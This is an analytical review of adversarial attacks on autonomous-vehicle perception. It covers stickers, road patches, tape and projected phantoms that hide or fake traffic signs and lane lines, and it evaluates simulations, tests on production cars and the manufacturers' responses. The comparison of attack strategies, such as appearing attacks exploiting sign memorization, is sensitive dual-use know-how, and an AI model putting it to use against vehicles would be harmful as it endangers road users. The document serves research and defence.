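| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*) | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66% |
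| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Most of the misses would have happened without any attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The tracker had little to correct in this case because the stickers barely affected the detector at the distances that mattered.

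By contrast, the result against Faster R-CNN was weak because the researchers used a different trained version of that detector than Zhao's team had, so they were partly testing whether the pattern would transfer between versions.

### The redesigned attack

The same team then designed SysAdv, an attack built around the car's braking distance. It changes two things about how an attacker computes a pattern.

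A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it grows slowly at first and then quickly as the car gets close. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so most frames show a small sign. SysAdv weights the sizes accordingly, whereas earlier designs weighted them all equally. SysAdv also ignores distances that can't affect the outcome, either because the detector wouldn't find even an unaltered sign from so far away or because the car could no longer stop in time.

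The researchers printed new signs, filmed them as before and repeated the simulation.

| Detector | Speed | Violations, old pattern | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues write that the violation rate increased "by around 70%". The rate started at zero, so they must mean percentage points. The six results average 72%, or 43 violations in 60 runs. The 10% result needed a further change to the pattern, without which the car always stopped. Weighting the sizes alone raised the average to only 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%.

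The earlier null result was therefore about the old designs. It didn't show that trackers and planners protect cars from altered signs in general.

The share of fooled frames predicted these outcomes poorly. SysAdv fooled YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames on average, less than the 71.2% for the old stickers on YOLO v2, yet it made the car run the stop sign in eight of ten trials at 30 mph. Speed mattered more, because it determines how close the car can get before it has to brake. At 35 mph the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the sign, and the pattern hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph the car can wait until about 10 metres, which gives the detector time to find the sign at close range, where hiding it is hardest. The same pattern worked in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

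### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulator dropped the sign at random, independently in each frame. On a road, misses tend to cluster, because consecutive frames look almost the same. Scattered misses rarely delete a track, but the same number in a row might, so random dropping could understate the effect of the old attacks. It could also overstate the effect of SysAdv, because the few remaining detections might be consecutive and start a track. For Zhao and colleagues' sign at 30 mph, this makes little difference, because missing one frame in eleven wouldn't delete a track wherever the miss occurred.

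The phone footage may also differ from what a moving car records. Each detection rate came from at least 400 frames, many times more than a car would capture in one pass at 30 mph. The phone must have moved much more slowly or made many passes, and slow filming would have avoided most of the motion blur.

The results for clean signs are inconsistent. The paper first reports that the car obeyed them at all three speeds, but its comparison with SysAdv, which it limits to settings where the car obeyed clean signs, leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The detection rates support excluding YOLO v2 at 35 mph, because the car would have to brake about 20 metres from the sign and the detector found no clean signs beyond that distance. Ten runs per setting is also a small sample. If the true violation rate were 25%, ten runs would still produce no violations about 6% of the time.

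Hard braking also helped the car avoid violations. In another test at 35 mph, the researchers compared hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, with gentle braking, at 3.4. With hard braking, the old pattern for YOLO v5 again caused no violations. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentle braking moves the decision point from about 20 metres to 36, where the old pattern hid the sign in every frame. But at that distance YOLO v5 detected a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames, and the paper gives no violation rate for clean signs in this test, so some of the violations might have happened without the pattern.

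The null result doesn't extend to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also simulated a person wearing a T-shirt with an older published pattern, and the car hit the person in 47% of runs. With a SysAdv version of the shirt, the figure was 82%. The paper doesn't report collisions with a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused. The simulated car had no separate emergency braking system. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes a simulation of openpilot in which emergency braking takes priority over all other safety measures. That setup would be a more demanding test of the T-shirts.

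An earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues supports the main finding, though the two studies share several researchers. They tested three published stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Two of the attacks never caused a violation. The third, the ShapeShifter pattern by Chen and colleagues, succeeded only at 10 mph, even though it hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres.

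The worked example above can be adapted to show how much of the approach an attacker must hide the sign for. At 10 mph, a car needs less than 2 metres to stop and travels about 9 metres in the two seconds before its track of the sign lapses, so hiding the sign for roughly the last 11 metres is enough. At 15 mph, the attacker must hide it for about the last 17 metres. The team also compared the simulator with 20 real recordings of an approach to the ShapeShifter sign. Simulated and real detection results had an average correlation of 0.75, which reasonably supports the simulated detections but doesn't test the simulated braking.

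### Turning the tracker against the car

An attacker can also target the car's tracking of other vehicles. Jia and colleagues proposed an attack in which a pattern makes the detector report a vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treats the shift as movement and predicts that the vehicle will continue in that direction. When the detector reports the true position again, the tracker no longer matches the vehicle to its old track.

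The attack had to fool the detector in two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only made the detector miss the car succeeded at most 25% of the time.

With the recommended settings, the false track lasts up to two seconds, which could make a car brake for a parked vehicle that seems to be pulling out. The real vehicle goes untracked for only 0.2 seconds after the detector finds it again. A car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres in that time, which would rarely be enough to cause a collision unless the pattern also kept hiding the vehicle from the detector.

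The researchers showed this by digitally altering 20 video clips they had selected as suitable. They didn't print the pattern or let the errors affect a car's driving. The experiment shows that tracking doesn't always protect a car, but it doesn't establish whether a printed pattern could shift a detection precisely enough on the road.

### Why stopping a car is easier than steering it

Wong and colleagues attacked three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, instead of assembling a system from standard parts. The programs came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for programs that drive in the CARLA simulator, and ran with their original code and settings. The attacker knew the parameters of each program's neural network but had no access to the rest of the software.

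In the stopping attacks, a patch covering at least four square metres of a straight road halted all three cars, and none completed its route. The team repeated the test on TCP three times with the same result. TCP drove past a patch of random noise and past one computed without correcting for the simulator's lighting, so it was reacting to the patch's specific pattern and not just to a strange object on the road.

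The researchers computed a separate patch for each of the three programs. The method worked across programs, but the study doesn't show that a single printed patch would stop all three.

Steering attacks failed on TCP and NEAT, the two programs for which the study reports results. On a straight road, the researchers tried to send the car into the opposite lane, and at a right turn they tried to make it drive straight. The patches changed the direction the neural network proposed, but the cars stayed on course. Both programs have a GPS rule that overrides a direction too far from the planned route.

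TCP left its lane only after the researchers switched this rule off. NEAT stayed in its lane even then, probably because of how its controller converts a proposed path into steering. The team calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. It may not prevent them in the others.

False stops are harder to filter out than steering errors. A program can check steering against the GPS route, but GPS doesn't show whether something is blocking the road, so overruling a decision to brake could be dangerous.

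The study gives no steering results for Rails, which would have been the most informative program for a steering test. Rails' network produces steering and braking commands directly and doesn't use GPS points, so it lacks the rule that protected TCP and NEAT.

The tests also covered only two places in one simulated town. The programs date from 2021 and 2022, use only cameras to see the road and, as far as the researchers know, don't run on any deployed car. The team also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which removed one of the main difficulties of printing a pattern for outdoor use.

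Steering attacks have worked on other software. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 attack on lane centring, the driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A road patch that looked like dirt made the system steer out of the lane, and did so within a driver's reaction time, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026). Lane centring follows road markings and may have no planned route to check them against, so the protection that Wong and colleagues found in TCP and NEAT may not apply to it.

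### What most studies leave out

Few researchers test how a detection error affects the rest of the driving system. In the 2022 review by Shen and colleagues, only 25.4% of the attacks and defences had any system-level evaluation, and only 7.4% of the attacks on camera-based object detection did. By contrast, all the drone attacks in a comparable review had such an evaluation, as did 94% of the attacks on speech and speaker recognition. The gap exists partly because a research vehicle can cost US$250,000 and a crash test needs a safe site. Simulators are cheaper, but researchers still have to adapt them to each attack.

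Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues looked for attacks that had caused system-level failures. Their search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 met their criteria. These counts don't measure how often attacks succeed or fail, because the search terms were very broad, the team discarded most papers on the basis of their venue or title, and it excluded papers that reported no system-level failure. About half of the 21 papers involve changing the road scene around a car. The others include work on malware, tampering with a model's training and attacks on drones.

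Even a system-level test can assume conditions that an attacker wouldn't have. In a 2025 review of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues traced each type of attack from the sensor to the vehicle's movement and noted what had to be true at each step. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested on a system that combined several sensors.

One attack falsifies GPS signals to distort a car's lidar data. It requires even more than white-box knowledge, because the attacker must have the lidar image from the victim's car.

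Other papers demonstrate an error in a single frame, but a car may react only if the error persists across frames. In one study of attacks that make a car mispredict another vehicle's path, sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it once.

Researchers often connect a few neural networks and treat the result as a driving system. Earlier studies attacked a neural network that predicts how objects will move, but Apollo uses that network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on lane information. An attack that works on the network in isolation would therefore often have no effect on Apollo.

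Zhang and colleagues made these assessments by hand, so they are expert judgements rather than measurements. They asked 15 vehicle security specialists to each check the analysis of a paper the specialist had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the analysis correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty.

Hiding and appearing attacks also have to work at different distances. A hiding attack has to work before the car reaches the point where it must brake, while a false obstacle has to seem close enough to require braking. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack worked best at that close range. A tracker with the recommended settings registers a false object after only six consecutive detections.

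The review adds that a hidden stop sign leads to harm only if the car has no map showing the sign and the traffic makes failing to stop harmful. The simulations above assumed both conditions.

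## How often do published attacks work on cars sold to the public?

SysAdv worked in simulation partly because its designers had full access to the detector it attacked. Attackers rarely have that access to a production car. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore measured how often published patterns transfer from surrogate models to four cars on sale to the public. They found only a few earlier tests of printed patterns, each on a single car.

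### Four cars on a car park roof

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, it lists five models without saying which one it didn't test: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognises stop signs but not speed limits, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits but not stop signs, and Car 2 recognises both, so there were five recognition functions to attack.

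The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models outdoors: the stickers from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, the patterns by Zhao and colleagues, and those from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them after consulting the original researchers. It computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

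The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They drove each car towards each sign three times, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. They used the later point for speed limits because these cars display a new limit only when they are about halfway past the sign.

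The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. The table shows how many of the three runs each attack won.

| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stickers | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
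| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%.

The team compares this 6.67% with 51.6%, the average transfer rate in the three original papers. The gap is hard to interpret because the 51.6% measures detector-level success on research models, while the 6.67% measures system-level success.

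The 6.67% also averages over choices an attacker could make. Someone planning to attack a driver of Car 2 could rent the same model, try all six stop-sign patterns and keep one that works. For that attacker, the average matters less than the fact that at least one pattern fooled one of the five recognition functions. These patterns would not work against the other three cars.

The published transfer rates were a poor guide to which patterns would work on the cars. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while one version of the stickers, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, worked on Car 2 in all three runs. It was just as hard to predict which surrogate model to use, since the stickers worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's pattern only when computed on YOLO v5.

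### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues discovered spatial memorization while looking for the cause of the failures. They parked each car, held up a sign by the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a minute, but Car 1 never did. Car 2 displayed the stop sign until the car passed the spot, and the speed limits appeared on the dashboard after the cars had driven by. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

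The design makes sense for drivers because a speed limit starts at the sign. The car has to store the number until it gets there, even if a lorry blocks the camera's view.

It also means that the average share of fooled frames can be a misleading measure of an attack. The slides for the team's conference talk give the example of a pattern that has no effect for half of the car's approach and works perfectly for the other half, so its average success is 50%. If the pattern is meant to hide a real sign, it always fails, because the car detects the sign while the pattern has no effect and then remembers it, but if it is meant to make a false sign appear, it always succeeds, because the car remembers the false sign.

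The team turned this idea into two formulas, one for hiding attacks and one for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

- *d* is the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, and *n* is the number of equal stretches into which the researchers divide it.
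- *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works.
- *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time in which it can detect and store a sign.

The car travels *vt* metres while storing a sign, so each stretch contains *d*/(*nvt*) chances to store one. The first formula gives the probability that a hiding attack succeeds at every chance, and the second gives the probability that an appearing attack succeeds at least once.

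Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph can read a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to store it. It then has three chances, one in each 13-metre stretch. If a pattern works in 90%, 80% and 50% of frames in the three stretches, its average is 73%. The formulas give:

- hiding: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%
- appearing: 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 99%

At 15 mph the car has twice as many chances. The hiding attack's success falls to 13%, while the appearing attack's rises to 99.99%.

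These calculations treat the stretches as independent. But a pattern that fools the detector at 30 metres will often fool it at 20 metres too, so the formula probably makes hiding look somewhat harder than it is and appearing somewhat easier. The formula also uses the share of fooled frames as the chance of getting through a whole stretch. How reasonable that is depends on how the car stores signs. A pattern that works in half the frames will almost never hide a sign for a full second if the car stores the sign after one detected frame, but it almost always will if the car requires a long unbroken run of detections.

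### Published attacks under the new measure

Wang and colleagues printed the three stop-sign attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and applied the formula to both the models the attacks were designed to fool and six other research models. The system-level figures are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Original model, frames | Original model, system level | Six other models, frames | Six other models, system level |
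|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The stickers score badly on their original model, despite near-perfect results beyond 20 metres, because they worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At that range, a car with spatial memorization would still have time to store the sign.

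The averages for the other six models may hide large differences between them. A pattern that completely fooled one model and had no effect on the other five would average about 17%, and such a split would resemble the results on the production cars.

The formula also reverses the ranking of Zhao's two attacks. On the original model, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack. At system level, the appearing attack scores 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the other models, the appearing attack scores 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

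When Wang's team added Zhao's two-pattern design to another appearing attack, the share of frames in which the attack succeeded rose from under 70% to over 80%. The system-level success rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster was already detected often enough for the attack to nearly always succeed.

### Does memorization explain the failures?

The transfer figures average 12.6% at system level, which would mean about four successes in 30 combinations. At that rate, two successes could easily occur by chance. Wang and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on production cars.

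Spatial memorization doesn't explain the results for individual cars well. Car 1 had none, so it should have been the easiest to attack, but it resisted all six stop-sign patterns. Car 2 remembered signs for at least a minute, yet it was the only car that an attack fooled. It remembered both stop signs and speed-limit signs, so memorization can't explain why its stop-sign function failed and its speed-limit function didn't.

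Memorization may still matter, since only Car 1 lacked it. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the 30 combinations, there would have been a 63% chance that both involved cars with memorization. The scoring may also have made Car 1 look more resistant than it was. An attack on a stop sign was counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If a brief display was enough, Car 1 had to detect the sign only once, much like a car with memorization.

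The two successful patterns probably hid the stop sign from Car 2's detector almost completely, because they worked despite memorization. If Car 2 could read the sign from 20 metres, it had about nine seconds at 5 mph to detect and store it. A pattern with an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for all nine seconds in 39% of runs, and would do so three times in a row only 6% of the time.

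The 28 failures are harder to interpret. A car with memorization would show the sign on the dashboard whether a pattern hid it for 70% of the approach or did nothing. Most of these patterns may not have transferred, or some may have transferred partially and failed because of the car's memory. The manufacturers could find out by examining the detector's output frame by frame.

A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the cars use different detectors, and the surrogates happened to resemble Car 2's stop-sign detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that carmakers may also tune their systems to avoid false alarms, or tune them differently for each type of sign, but they had no way to check.

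### How far the results extend

With only three runs per combination, an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The team argues that more runs would probably have given the same results, because each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. That makes the result more stable, but it also means a single lucky detection can hide an attack's partial success.

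The low speed probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but only two seconds at 35 mph. If a pattern had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula would give it a 24% chance of success at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. Motion blur might reduce the advantage of higher speeds. So the failures are weaker evidence about ordinary roads than they first appear.

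Rebuilding the attacks also introduced some uncertainty, although the team tested its versions against the original models. The rebuilt stickers worked in 60.5% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. For the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the figures were 98.7% and 98.8%. Zhao's attack did better than in the original paper, at 84.5% against 60.5%. Poor copying therefore probably doesn't explain the failures. But the patterns used on the cars were made with surrogate models that sometimes differed from the original ones, so the study doesn't show how well the original teams' own prints would have worked.

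Maps are also an unlikely reason, since no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof. On a real road, a car that combines its camera with a map might be harder to fool than these tests suggest. However, the team found 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and the websites and manuals for 12 of them mention only a camera.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too high because the team counted the sales of all five brands on the list, including the one it didn't test, and assumed that a single model represents each brand's whole range. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, excluding it lowers the share to about 19%.

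The team reported its results to all the manufacturers and agreed with them to keep the models anonymous. Anonymity protects drivers of Car 2, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test or checking whether a software update has fixed the weakness.

The study leaves out attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another. Their success would depend on how the car handles conflicting detections. If the car keeps the first sign it stores, the attack has to work from far away, when the camera image of the sign has little detail. If a later detection replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work over the last stretch before the sign.

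### Earlier tests on single cars

Two earlier tests of altered speed limit signs had better results, partly because they gave the attacker more attempts or the car fewer.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a team from Harman's automotive security unit attacked one unnamed car on a test track in Israel. The team had no access to the car's sign-recognition model, so it used its own classifier to design about 1,500 altered signs. It then showed them on a television, filmed the screen from many angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of views. It chose by hand which of these to print.

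Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car in almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. These laps are stronger evidence than the car park test of whether a pattern can work at normal speeds. But the 40% applies to a small selection of the most promising designs. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer.

The studies also scored runs differently. The Harman team counted a run as a failure if the car didn't react to the sign, which Wang's team would have counted as a successful hiding attack. The Harman team counted a run as a success if the sign froze the recognition system for about a minute, as some did. Its success rate might have been higher under the rules of Wang's later study.

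The Harman test shows how an attacker can benefit from trying many patterns. If each pattern had an independent 6.67% chance of working on a given car, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 75% chance of finding at least one that worked. The real chances aren't independent, because some cars are evidently much easier to fool than others. Still, an attacker doesn't need most patterns to work, and the Harman team did its first round of screening without the car.

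The test in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* provides much weaker evidence. The researchers drove a new 2021 car, which read only speed limits, past two altered 40 km/h signs. One alteration was designed to hide the sign from the car, and the other to make the car mistake it for a different sign. The car didn't display 40 after passing either sign. Wang and colleagues report that the researchers told them they had tried each attack only once.

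Even without an attack, the two production cars that Tsuruoka and colleagues tested missed a sign in 5% and 10% of runs. Two misses in a row would be unlikely at those rates, so the patterns probably had some effect on the 2021 car. But two drives are too few to show how reliable that effect was, and the rebuilt hiding attack then failed in all 30 runs on the four later cars.

### False signs

If the formulas are right, appearing attacks should work much better than hiding attacks on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, published in November 2025 by a group that included two members of Wang's team, tested this on two cars from leading brands. Its method, DiffSign, uses an AI image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art, and adjusts them until a surrogate detector identifies them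 as a particular sign.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm across and placed them straight ahead of the car or to one side. The posters were meant to make the cars display a 5 km/h limit and, on one car, also a "Children Crossing" warning. The researchers drove past ten times in each set-up, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97% of runs.

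This is a striking result for a black-box attack, but the pictures' resemblance to signs may explain some of it. In the team's survey, 21% of people thought that a DiffSign picture contained the real sign, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. The researchers don't report driving the cars past a similar picture made without the surrogate detector, which would have shown how much the optimization contributed. Optimization was essential in digital tests on a research detector, where the false speed limits worked only 0.3% of the time without it.

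Making a symbol appear on the dashboard is also easier than making the car react. A false stop sign can stop a car only if the car detects it early enough to begin braking. In DiffSign's simulator tests, its poster stopped the car in all ten runs. Zhao's appearing attack never stopped it, because the detector recognised the attack only at about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. The formula for appearing attacks counts a detection at any distance as a success, even if it comes too late to make the car brake.

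The tests on production cars vary too much in method to combine into one success rate.

| Test | Production cars | Attack | Speed and repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | 1 | Misread speed limits | 30–70 km/h, several laps | About 40% of the selected signs worked |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 1 | Hidden or misread 40 km/h sign | One run per attack | Correct limit not displayed |
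| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Hidden stop and 25 mph signs | 8 km/h, three runs | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Tsuruoka and colleagues | 2 | Reflective patches on a 30 km/h sign | 5 km/h, 20 runs | Correct recognition fell from 19 runs to 8, and from 18 to 5 |
| *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* | 2 | False 5 km/h and "Children Crossing" signs | Speed not stated, ten runs per set-up | 97% of runs |

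The reflective patches show that hiding attacks can be practical despite spatial memorization. They worked in most runs, at an even lower speed than in the car park test. They rely on reflected headlights, so they may depend less on the details of a particular neural network than a printed pattern does.

Publication probably makes the attacks look more successful than they are. A team that designs a new attack and tries it on one car has much more reason to report a success than a failure, which may be why the tests of new attacks in the table all report some success. Wang's team tested other people's attacks and could publish an interesting paper whatever the outcome. The low success rate it found is therefore the better guide to how well an existing hiding pattern works on a car that the pattern's designers never tested.

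## How have manufacturers answered, and does a supervising driver remove the danger?

Most of the researchers who fooled production cars in the tests above didn't name the car, so its manufacturer never had to defend it in public. Three teams that published in 2019 and 2020 named the companies, Tesla and Mobileye, and both replied. Tesla makes its own driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Mobileye supplies cameras and recognition software to many carmakers, including Tesla until 2016.

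### Stickers at a junction

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, looked for ways to mislead the lane detection of a Tesla Model S and published the results as *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The group had broken into the car's Autopilot computer to study the software, but its attacks on lane detection didn't require hacking the target car.

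The team first tried to hide a real lane line. Patches around the line made it vanish from the car's display, but the team thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. It concluded that the lane detection was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and half-covered lines.

A system that can detect a lane from a few worn fragments might also detect one that doesn't exist. The team therefore put a few small stickers on the road in the middle of a junction, where there were no lane lines. Autopilot treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right and followed them across the junction into the oncoming lane.

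Tesla told CyberScoop that the sticker attack was "not a realistic concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so (*‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot to drive into the wrong lane*). The company also said that the report didn't qualify for the payments it offers people who find security flaws, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the research on Twitter, writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual," the South China Morning Post reported.

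Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's responses alongside its findings and stood by the findings. The lab argues in its paper that the car steered using only the lane lines its camera detected, and that a car able to recognize that a lane leads into oncoming traffic would have ignored the stickers.

Enrique Dans, a business school professor, sided with Tesla in an interview with FreightWaves. He compared the stickers to a booby trap and doubted that anyone could set a proper limit for this kind of interference. The comparison is fair as far as blame goes, but stray tape or paint left over from roadworks might cause the same mistake without anyone intending harm.

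Keen's paper doesn't report the number of runs, the car's speed or how long a driver would have had to react, so it neither supports nor refutes Tesla's claim that overriding is easy. The trick also probably depends on a gap in the road markings. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, later simulated false lane lines against openpilot on roads that already had real ones. They tried solid white lines in many positions within a 12-metre stretch (Keen's stickers covered less than 5 metres), but even the most effective took the car out of its lane in only 2.5% of scenarios.

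### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee spent 18 months on the work it published as *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign, then showed the altered sign to two 2016 Teslas, whose Mobileye EyeQ3 cameras read it as 85. They removed stickers to find the point at which the attack would fail, but a short strip of black tape on the 3 was still enough to make the camera read 85.

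The computed pattern was therefore unnecessary, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that crude changes are often enough for attackers. Anyone with tape could copy the result, although the researchers needed the classifier to get started.

When the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever in these cars, the car took the misread limit as its target speed and began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that figure is the difference between the actual and misread limits, not the speed the cars gained in McAfee's demonstration.

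The attack required a car with the old camera and the right cruise-control feature, and the driver had to double-tap the lever after the camera had misread the sign. According to McAfee, it also seemed to work only the first time the driver engaged the feature. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee called its testing of that camera "very limited". Teslas then on sale no longer used Mobileye cameras and didn't appear to read speed limit signs at all.

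McAfee told both companies about its findings roughly five months before publishing them. Both thanked the researchers, but neither planned to fix the cameras already on the road. In Beene (2020), *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving test*, Mobileye said that the same change could fool human drivers, that it had designed the camera to assist a driver and not to support autonomous driving, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as maps compiled from many cars.

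McAfee hardly disputed this. It could imagine a feasible scenario in which someone caused harm this way, but called the work "highly academic at this time". Steve Povolny, who led its threat research, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to try it until there were truly autonomous vehicles. Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, so his reassurance is weaker than it was.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, thought the danger was greater because an attacker doesn't need access to the car, only to "the world that we're in". She proposed a mandatory vision test for self-driving systems. She was right that access is easy, but McAfee's attack also required a particular car and a particular action by its driver.

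### Phantoms on roads and billboards

The Ben-Gurion University team that tested phantoms, which are brief images of signs and obstacles, had a longer dispute with the companies. It first tested a Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. A drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building beside a narrow campus road, and the device alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The device ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*.

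The team then tested a Tesla Model X. In one experiment the car braked suddenly for a picture of a person projected onto the road. In another it followed projected lane lines towards the oncoming lane, as Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* describes.

Later in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues replaced the projector with a screen. In *Demo*, they hid a stop sign in half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television powered by a second car beside it. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The television stood in for a hacked billboard, and the experiment didn't test a full-sized screen or a fast road.

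*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article on the university's website, reports that an image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, while an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla as well. Either figure fits the earlier point that a false object needs only a few good frames.

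The best-known answer attributed to Mobileye is that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" and nothing of interest, because the device had seen a picture of a street sign and accepted it. These may be a reporter's words rather than the company's. Threatpost printed them as what Mobileye had told the researchers, but they closely match an earlier Ars Technica article in which the reporter summarised a call with Mobileye executives.

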